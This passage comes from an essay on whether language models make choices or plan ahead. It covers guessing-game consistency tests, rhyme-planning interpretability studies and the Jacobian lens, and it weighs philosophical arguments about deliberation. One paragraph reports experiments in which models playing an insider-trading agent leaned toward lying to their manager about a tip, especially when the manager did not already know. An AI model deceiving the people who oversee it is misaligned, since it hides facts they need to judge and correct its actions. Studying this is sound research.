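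To see what the counts should look like, suppose a woman plays with only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. She thinks of 1 in 50% of her games, 2 in 30% and 3 in 20%. If we ask her "Is it 1?" in many fresh games, she will say yes half the time. For 2 and 3 the proportions will be 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. The sum would be 1 whatever her favourite numbers were, because in any game exactly one of the three questions has the answer yes. If *P*(*i*) is the probability that she thinks of *i*, then

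Σᵢ *P*(yes to "Is it *i*?") = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) = 1

This assumes that she answers honestly and picks her number before she hears the question. A chatbot that hasn't picked a number might instead treat each question as a stranger's guess. Most guesses are wrong, so it might say no every time, and then the sum would be 0.

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, did exactly that. Each went through 2,000 conversations without once saying yes. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out reasoning before it answers, reached 0.64. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1:

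| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers in 200 trials | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

Dividing the total by 200 gives a sum of 1.085, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the sum is not clearly different from 1. But a model can pass the test without having chosen a number. A program that said yes to each question with a probability of 0.1 would also get a sum of 1, and in a single game it might say yes to both 3 and 8. Someone with a number in mind would get 1 whatever the range, but the same version of GPT-4o got 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and only 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Its result near 1 with ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence.

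Huang and colleagues also tried a longer game, in which they asked the model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant or smaller than a golf ball. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, and they took its contradictions as further evidence that it had no object in mind. This evidence is much weaker, because GPT-4o avoided contradictions in only 21% of games even when they reminded it of its object at every question. Most of its contradictions must therefore have some other cause.

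### Choices the model can read back

A chatbot can keep a secret if it has somewhere to write it down. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that a hidden monologue naming the object would solve the problem. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that hosted Hangman, where the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, the model had to reveal its word. In each of the others, it had to say whether its word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. To pass, it had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest.

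Four models passed 2% to 12% of their games when given only the public conversation, and 82% to 98% when also given their private reasoning from earlier turns. One model passed all 50 of its games when a program had it rewrite a short private note after each turn and gave it the note on the next turn.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no chatbot limited to the public conversation can guarantee both consistent answers and a word that the conversation leaves open. They imagine two secret words that fit the conversation equally well and point out that the model would have to reply the same way in both cases. But this assumes that the secret could differ between runs with the same text. A host that always played "jazz" would answer consistently, and a player who saw only a few letters could not tell which word it was. Like regeneration, the proof rules out only a choice specific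 to the run.

Shkolnikov tested separately whether models make a secret choice and whether they can keep one. He told two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten. When the text included a statement that the model's secret choice was number 8, the model gave about 99.9% of its probability to 8. He also let the model draw an option at random and added the result to the conversation history. Its later answers matched the draw about 99% of the time, and when he asked for its reasons, it gave reasons for whichever option it had drawn. A model can therefore fluently explain a choice with reasons it did not have when it chose.

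In the guessing game, no object is a better choice than another, so a person who plays it also picks without deliberating, like Dennett's shopper reaching for a can of soup. Failing the game shows that a model can produce a claim to have made a choice when it has not. It doesn't show whether a model can settle on an answer in advance when the question gives a reason to prefer one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied such a case. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how probable the model would make each answer if it had to give one at that point:

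*δ* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

They treated the preference as settled once *δ* favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and the favoured answer did not change again. In the main tests this happened, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. The preference also settled early when the verdict was wrong, so *δ* tracks what the model will say rather than what is true.

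Unlike the hedgehog, this preference exists before the model states it. But it may not produce the verdict, because steering the activations shifted *δ* without reliably changing the model's written answer. We also cannot tell from *δ* whether the model arrived at its preference by comparing anything.

### Do language models only sample?

Some critics think the question is misconceived because a language model only draws likely words. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" because they use probabilities to mimic language without understanding it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a recent version of this view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They contrast a model's stochastic core with its "abductive appearance". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. In its stronger form,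 it involves comparing several explanations and accepting the best. A model that did this would be deliberating about what to answer.

In one example from Floridi and colleagues, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. The chatbot suggests that he slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and calls slipping plausible given the spill. Floridi and colleagues say that the model has only reproduced the form of such answers, which is common in the human writing it learned from. In another example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The reply ends by naming the battery as the most likely cause "based on your description", although the user has not described anything, which is the kind of mistake one would expect from a copied phrase. But both replies were made up for illustration, so they are not evidence about what any model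 does.

The random draw also does not rule out that the model compared possible answers, because the draw comes after the network has computed the probabilities. Shkolnikov gave his models an equipment log that contained seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The models usually gave the true answer a higher probability, but sampling could still return the false one. When the sampling settings left the false answer available, about one reply in five was false. In those replies, the draw selected the answer that the model had rated less likely. These results do not show why the models favoured the true answer.

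Floridi and colleagues say that the process is stochastic in effect even without a draw, because training began from random weights and extracted statistical patterns from text. But this describes the network's origins, and it could be true both of a network that compares two explanations of Bob's fall and of one that only repeats a familiar story about spilt coffee. One way to tell them apart would be to add that the floor was dry and that Bob is diabetic, and see whether the preferred explanation changes. Floridi and colleagues also make a testable prediction, that models will fail when a puzzle departs from familiar formats. Such failures would show that an ability is narrow, but a narrow ability may still involve comparing options. Leela's network, for example, looked ahead correctly in some puzzles but still chose the wrong move because it preferred safe ones.

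In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) states the sceptical argument mathematically. A Markov kernel *κ* is a rule that assigns to every context *x* a probability distribution *κ*(· | *x*) over what comes next. A language model is such a rule, and it has a finite number of possible contexts because its vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. Reasoning would then show up as regularities in *κ*. Two logically equivalent contexts should get nearly the same distribution, and a context containing the premises of a valid argument should give its conclusion a probability close to 1. Training only rewards the model for matching its data and does not enforce either regularity, so Højer concludes that apparent reasoning reflects patterns in the data.

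The description is accurate, but it also fits systems that plainly deliberate. AlphaZero assigns a move to every chess position, and in principle one could list all these moves in an enormous table. The table would not show the search that produced every entry. A language model cannot be storing such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts just ten tokens long, so the network has to compute its distributions, and the kernel does not describe how. Højer grants that the kernel is implicit and that this obscures its structure, and asks whether the added complexity should change how we think of the model's operations. It should when the question is deliberation, because whether a system compares options depends on what happens between the context and the distribution.

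The invariance test is still useful, although people would not always pass it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Højer cites on invariance, found that people choose differently between the same medical programmes depending on whether the description mentions lives saved or lives lost.

Both arguments assume that describing a system's mechanism rules out describing its reasons. Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is one form of this mistake. AlphaZero multiplies matrices and averages numbers, and it also rejects a queen capture because a knight can trap the queen. The description in terms of reasons is true because of how the program carries out those operations. We do not yet know which descriptions of this kind are true of a language model, and knowing that it samples does not settle the question.

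### Keshet's argument about responsibility

The most explicit argument of this kind appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means acting in ways that express commitments one can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
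3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as their own.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the premise about responsibility by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment. Most people would agree, but a system can deliberate without being responsible for what it does. For example, AlphaZero compares moves, and nobody blames it for losing. So one could accept Keshet's conclusion and still think some language models deliberate.

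In philosophy, intentionality means aboutness. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way, and when it is wrong, it is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's aboutness intrinsic, because her thought means something to her, and calls the thermometer's aboutness derived.

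Functionalists would deny that aboutness needs this extra ingredient, because they think the right causal role is enough. Keshet replies that equivalent input and output do not show that a system's states mean anything to it. That reply works against a view that considers only behaviour, but functionalists also consider a system's internal organisation. For example, the program that counted old letters of advice and the one that compared the jobs had the same output but different functional organisations.

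The premise about free will is less controversial than it sounds. Keshet takes free will to mean acting for reasons and owning the action, and does not require choices to be undetermined. This is close to the view of compatibilists, who think people can be free even if prior causes determine everything they do.

Most of the disagreement is about the claim that language models lack these capacities. Keshet is right that a random draw adds variability and not authorship, and Dennett gives a similar reason for not wanting a coin flip at the end of a decision. But Keshet also says that the variability reflects a draw from a learned distribution "rather than a process in which the system deliberates". That does not follow, because the network may have compared the options while computing the distribution.

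Keshet also relies on the claim that models are trained only to predict the next token of text that people wrote. This is true of the first stage of training, but in post-training a model also learns from replies it generated itself. This removes one of Keshet's grounds for denying that models respond to reasons, though it does not establish that they do.

His remaining reasons come from Searle's argument that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of how symbols could get meaning if they connect only to other symbols. Some models also process images and sound, but Keshet thinks their grounding is still limited, because text tends to dominate and the models often describe things that are not there.

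Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, including systems that generate several solutions and select one. He accepts that they explore alternatives but denies that they deliberate. They select by likelihood, consistency or an externally defined score, and in his view none of these involves recognising reasons as reasons.

Whether this is right depends on how the system selects its answer. Suppose a system writes five solutions to an arithmetic problem, three of which end in 12 and two in 15. If it returns 12 because 12 is more common, Keshet has a good case, since the system has counted its answers and would return a common mistake just as readily. But suppose it checks the working in each solution, finds the same error in all three that end in 12, and returns 15. Then the merits of the candidates decide the outcome, as they do in AlphaZero's search, where people also defined the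 scoring. Keshet could still object that the error is not a reason for the system itself, but that objection repeats the demand for intrinsic intentionality and no longer concerns how the system selects.

### Responding to reasons

Compatibilists usually ask whether an agent responds to reasons, meaning it would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different. Keshet says that language models fail this condition because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But a network could learn to respond to reasons by training on correlations in text, just as Leela learned to look ahead by training on the results of searches. Experiments can investigate whether a network has done so.

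Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) defends machine agency on these grounds. Following Dennett, Porter defines free will by functions such as weighing outcomes, keeping decisions in line with one's values and revising those decisions when new information arrives. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas, then added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter set the temperature to zero so that random sampling could not explain changes in the models' answers, and concluded that the models showed a capacity for rational deliberation.

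That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A model might change its verdict when a sister is added to the story because it has weighed an obligation to her, or because stories about sisters tend to end differently. Giving way to social pressure may even be a failure to respond to reasons. Porter's criteria also include discomfort at one's own inconsistencies, and a changed verdict cannot show whether a model feels any.

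Shkolnikov ran a better-controlled test. His models played a trading program called Alpha, which has bought shares after receiving an inside tip. Alpha is asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Its manager, Amy, already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the models preferred the false answer before any answer was sampled. When Amy did not know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The models' preferences therefore depended on a fact that matters to anyone deciding whether to lie, since a lie can only mislead someone who doesn't already know the truth.

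The dependence varied with the question's wording. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the wording was positive, but 8 points and 1 point when it was negative. In a more exploratory comparison, Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximise its returns. When concealing the tip protected the profit, this instruction made both models more inclined to conceal it, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. But it also made them slightly more inclined to conceal the tip when doing so would forfeit the profit, whereas an agent simply pursuing returns would have become less inclined to. So the models responded to one relevant consideration but did not consistently follow the goal they had been given.

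Better experiments could show that a model responds to reasons more or less reliably than this, but they could not establish intrinsic intentionality as Keshet describes it. Suppose researchers showed that a chatbot represents the jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore, compares their merits, and changes its recommendation whenever the relevant facts change. Keshet could accept all of this and still deny that the jobs mean anything to the chatbot. He does not say that a physical system cannot have intrinsic intentionality, but he gives no measurable sign of it. His conclusion about responsibility therefore depends on a philosophical premise that no experiment on the model can settle. A functionalist who rejects that premise can accept the facts about sampling without accepting the conclusion.

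## Rhymes planned in advance

Unlike the guessing game, a rhyming couplet gives a chatbot a reason to settle on a word early, because the second line has to make sense and end in the right sound. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes such couplets. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reached the last word, but they found "rabbit" in its activations before it began the second line.

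### "Rabbit" and "habit"

To find where the word came from, the researchers built a more readable copy of the network out of 30 million features. A feature is an internal pattern that is inactive most of the time and often stands for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They identified which features had contributed to "rabbit" in the copy. The copy only roughly matches the original, so they checked the result by suppressing or adding those features in the original model.

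The trace led back to the newline, the token that ends the first line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.

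The planned word also affected the words before it. The features for "rabbit" activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added the features for "rabbit" or "green", and in 70% of cases the second line ended with the added word. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line doesn't rhyme with "light", but its mention of a meadow leads naturally to "green".

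The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the readable copy may have lacked the right features. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes.

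### Planning forwards and backwards

Later researchers divided what Claude did into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents the goal, such as a rhyme word, before it is due, and this representation causes the word to appear. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the goal so that the goal fits. A model that improvises, without either kind of planning, chooses each word to fit the previous ones and finds a rhyme only at the end.

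Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word, and also works backwards from that word to choose the ones before it. In their example, a model completes "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from naming Austin later. But it would have written "is" next whatever the capital was, so it did not work backwards from "Austin" to "is". Backward planning resembles the deliberation of Aristotle's doctor, who also starts from the goal.

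Both conditions require causation because a probe can predict a future word that the model has not planned. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced that token's activations with those from a different story, the other story's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

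They found clearer planning over a much shorter distance. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write the article before the noun that determines it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". Silencing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right, and multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had gotten wrong.

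*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports similar planning in computer code. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote the name of the list and then a comma, which made room for an instruction containing the number 1, which refers to the second element. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. On other coding tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

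The same model also completed the carrot couplet, with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had planned the rhyme, because the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. A successful rhyme is therefore poor evidence that a model planned it, even when Claude had planned the same rhyme for that line.

### Couplets in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they study open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning.

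To test for backward planning, the researchers collected second lines written with and without this steering and removed the last word from each. They then had the model supply a last word while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original lines. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling would, but the changed words did not prepare for the new rhyme any better.

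Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They used ten rhyme families, sets of words with the same ending sound, such as "-ight". To steer a model from one family to another, they computed a pattern from 85 first lines in each family and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme had without steering.

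To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Gemma2 9B, for example, had originally written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", to rhyme with "wing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A model that sees only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" has no rhyme to complete, so if it still supplies "light", the other words must have led to it. All 23 models completed their own lines with a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and they did about as well on lines written under steering as on the others.

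This result could arise without the model working backwards from a rhyme. Many first lines in the "-ight" family end in words like "night" and "light", so the steering pattern may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. A model steered towards the subject of light would tend to write "golden" and then "light" even without planning a rhyme. Maar and colleagues' experiment with questions is harder to explain this way, because it involved the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the noun's sound rather than its meaning. When they steered models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", the article tended to change from "an" to "a" in all 23 models.

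Maar and colleagues, like Hanna and Ameisen, tested Qwen-3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, so a difference in models cannot fully explain their different conclusions about couplets, but a difference in their tests might. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where it could still supply a rhyme, and kept steering the model. Both strongly influence the last word, so a small contribution from the middle of the second line would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak contribution could show up. Both results would make sense if the middle of the second line makes the rhyme somewhat more likely but adds little when the model can also attend to the word it has to rhyme with.

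### Looking back at the rhyme word

The evidence for forward planning has a different weakness. Steering at the end of the first line may change the sound the model has to match rather than a word it has already chosen. If a model generates its second line without planning ahead, and uses the activations at "grab it" only when it needs a rhyme, changing those activations will still change its last word.

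Hanna and Ameisen's own account of the larger Qwen-3 models is similar. The models write most of the second line with little planning. Certain features then signal that the line is nearly over, and attention brings the rhyming sound forward from the end of the first line. When the researchers activated these features early, the models rhymed early, sometimes more than once in the same line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models take the rhyme from the newline or from the rhyme word itself. They used Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline, most strongly in the larger models. The researchers then used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues had with Leela's chess network. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear", and the second line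 began "and hoped that". Replacing the activations at one token in the "fright" version with those from the "fear" version could produce "and hoped that someone would appear".

The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at a token. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the newline |
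|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the newline clearly mattered. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the rhyme word had a strong effect in the early layers, but most of that effect disappeared around layer 30. The newline then became the stronger influence, with its effect reaching 63% at layer 33. They traced most of this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the newline. The other models also had information about the rhyme at the newline, but hardly used it.

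Maar and colleagues' results largely agree with this. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no effect on the rhyme in four smaller models (0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters). When he added a feature for a word at the newline, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Replacing all the activations at the newline with those from another poem changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin does not think this refutes the result for Claude, because his models were far smaller and he had to find features by a different method.

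Even in Gemma 3 27B, the newline may hold only a copy of the sound to match. In Claude, it held particular words, but there is less evidence of this in open models. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. They shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

Much of the disagreement about open models is therefore over what counts as a plan. In most of them, a sound represented at the end of the first line determines the rhyme, and some researchers call this forward planning. But there is little evidence that these models choose the last word of the second line before they start it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". Nearly all the open models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, as did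 Maar and colleagues, so the results may underestimate how much current frontier models plan.

### Routes the model does not take

Deliberation needs at least two options, whereas a plan needs only one goal. Claude's couplet seems to meet this condition, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline and suppressing one let the other replace it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues looked more systematically for options the model did not take in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). They trained small language models to write out a route from a start to a goal through a network of numbered points, given a list of the connections in random order. Every problem had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points.

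When a model gave one of the correct routes, the researchers asked whether its activations before the answer also contained information about the other. They first trained networks to compress these activations, and each route, into one of a limited number of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

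*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

Here *A* is the code for the activations, *B* is the code for a route, and the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose each code is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the codes are unrelated, every pair has a probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. If the codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit, because one code determines the other. If they match three times out of four, it is about 0.19 bits.

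Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the mutual information for the untaken correct route by that for the decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean the activations were equally informative about both. Routes had four points in short problems and six in long ones, including the start and goal. Models trained the usual way, to predict the next token, had a ratio of 7.60 on short problems and 1.45 on long ones. They solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.29 on short problems and 1.82 on long ones.

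The routes had no intermediate points in common, so information about the chosen route could not also be information about the other correct one. The models therefore seem to have distinguished the routes that reach the goal from the decoy. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning, so a ratio of 7.60 does not mean that a model gave the untaken route 7.6 times as much consideration as the decoy. They also did not change the activations, so the information may have had no influence on the route the model chose.

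Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims: that a model's activations contain information about an option it does not take, that the model has worked out where that option leads, and that this information affected its choice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have evidence for the first claim, but their experiment does not test the third. Sion tried to decode untaken options under tighter controls, using pairs of problems in which the chosen option stayed the same but a different unchosen option led onwards. The decoder was right 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. Sion does not conclude that the information was absent, since the decoder may have been too weak to find it.

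Even with better evidence that the untaken route mattered, the path-finding task could not show that a model had weighed the two correct routes against each other. Both were the same length and reached the same goal, so the model had no reason to prefer either, as with Dennett's soup cans. A better task would give one route a larger penalty and then vary the penalties. If the model compared the routes, its choice should depend on the penalties, and altering its representation of a penalty should change which route it chooses.

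The couplet also doesn't show that the model represented how good each possible ending would be. "Carrot" and "grab it" both suggest "rabbit", while only "grab it" suggests "habit", so the model may have chosen "rabbit" just because two cues added up. In the chess experiments, by contrast, damaging what Leela's network represented about a later move made it less likely to play the first move of that line.

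Changing the first line could help researchers tell whether the model chooses a rhyme on its merits or by association. In "The rabbit saw a carrot and had to grab it", the associations with "rabbit" are even stronger, but repeating the word at the end of the next line would be clumsy. If the model then planned "habit", researchers could look for whatever in its activations represented the repetition, remove it, and see whether "rabbit" returned. If it did, that would be evidence that the model had rejected "rabbit" because of the repetition, and not just because "habit" was more active.

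## Reasoning inside the model that is never written down

A rhyme that a model has planned appears in its output a few words later, but other words may influence a reply without ever appearing in it. If a user asks "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", Claude can answer "8" without mentioning spiders. It may have identified the animal first, or it may only have linked the wording to a familiar number. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a tool for reading such unspoken words. They ran most of their experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

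### A lens for unspoken words

The tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at one layer and one token into a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activations would generally make the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change those at the last layer, and average the result over many texts:

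*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(last, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) stands for the activations at layer *l* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that gives the effect of each activation at layer *l* on each activation at the last layer. To read some activations *h* at layer *l*, the researchers multiply them by *J*ₗ and then apply the network's own final steps:

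lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

The norm rescales the numbers, and *W* turns them into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The lens can show "spider" and not just "8" because it averages a pattern's effects over many texts. Suppose a pattern in the activations stands for spiders. On the question about legs, adding a little of it raises the score of "8", so a lens built from that question alone might label the pattern "8". On other texts, adding it does nothing for "8" but sometimes makes "spider" more likely. If it raises the score of "8" by 2 in one text out of 1,000, the average increase is 0.002. If it raises the score of "spider" by 0.1 in 300 of those texts, the average increase is 0.03, 15 times as large. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts to separate what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say from its use in one context.

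An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. When Claude answered one question with "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (the researchers number the layers from 0 to 100), while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

At each layer, the lens assigns one pattern to every token in the vocabulary. Almost any activations could be built from enough of these patterns, so the researchers count only what a small number of them can reproduce, usually no more than 25. They call this the J-space, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the next token. In between, from about layer 38 to layer 92, they often show words for things that are neither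 in the prompt nor about to be written. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top reading was first 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

### Swapping one word for another

Reading a word from the model's activations does not show that the model uses it, so the researchers intervened. They measured how much of each of two patterns the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged.

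The researchers began with a silent choice like the one in the guessing game, telling Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. When they swapped the pattern for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on what the model writes. But the researchers also derived a pattern for each concept without the lens, using Claude's activations when someone asked it about that concept. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

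The question about legs is a harder test, because "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that require one unspoken step. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

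Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so Claude seems to use the animal before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap had instead worked because the pattern for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and replacing it with "ant" also added some of the pattern for "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

This check worked less well in another model. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He and two collaborators tried similar questions on Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker open model, and found that swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate words. He suspects that their questions were too easy and relied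 on closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

Claude's answers about countries show that one internal pattern can serve several tasks. When researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan. If Claude stored the country separately for each kind of question, one edit would not have changed all the answers. Swaps worked less often with other subjects. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, none of 48 with numbers, and 76 of 192 overall. Most failures involved concepts that were only faintly present in the J-space before the swap.

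The lens also adds to the evidence on rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning". This is the backward planning that researchers have struggled to find in open models.

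These results are good evidence that Claude does reasoning it does not write down. But working out that the animal is a spider and then recalling how many legs it has is a chain of steps, not a choice between options. A small game in the study comes closer to a choice. Claude saw a record of its past choices between A and B, the last of which was A, and read that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. The researchers told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. Before it answered, the lens showed words like "repeat" if it was happy and "switch" if it was sad. When the researchers swapped these plans, Claude's answer reversed, so the plan caused the choice. It is less clear that Claude formed the plan by comparing the options, since a simple rule (repeat after a good outcome, switch after a bad one) would produce the same plan.

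### Fluent text without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues used a passage in Spanish to compare tasks that depend on the same fact. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read its instructions.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
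| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

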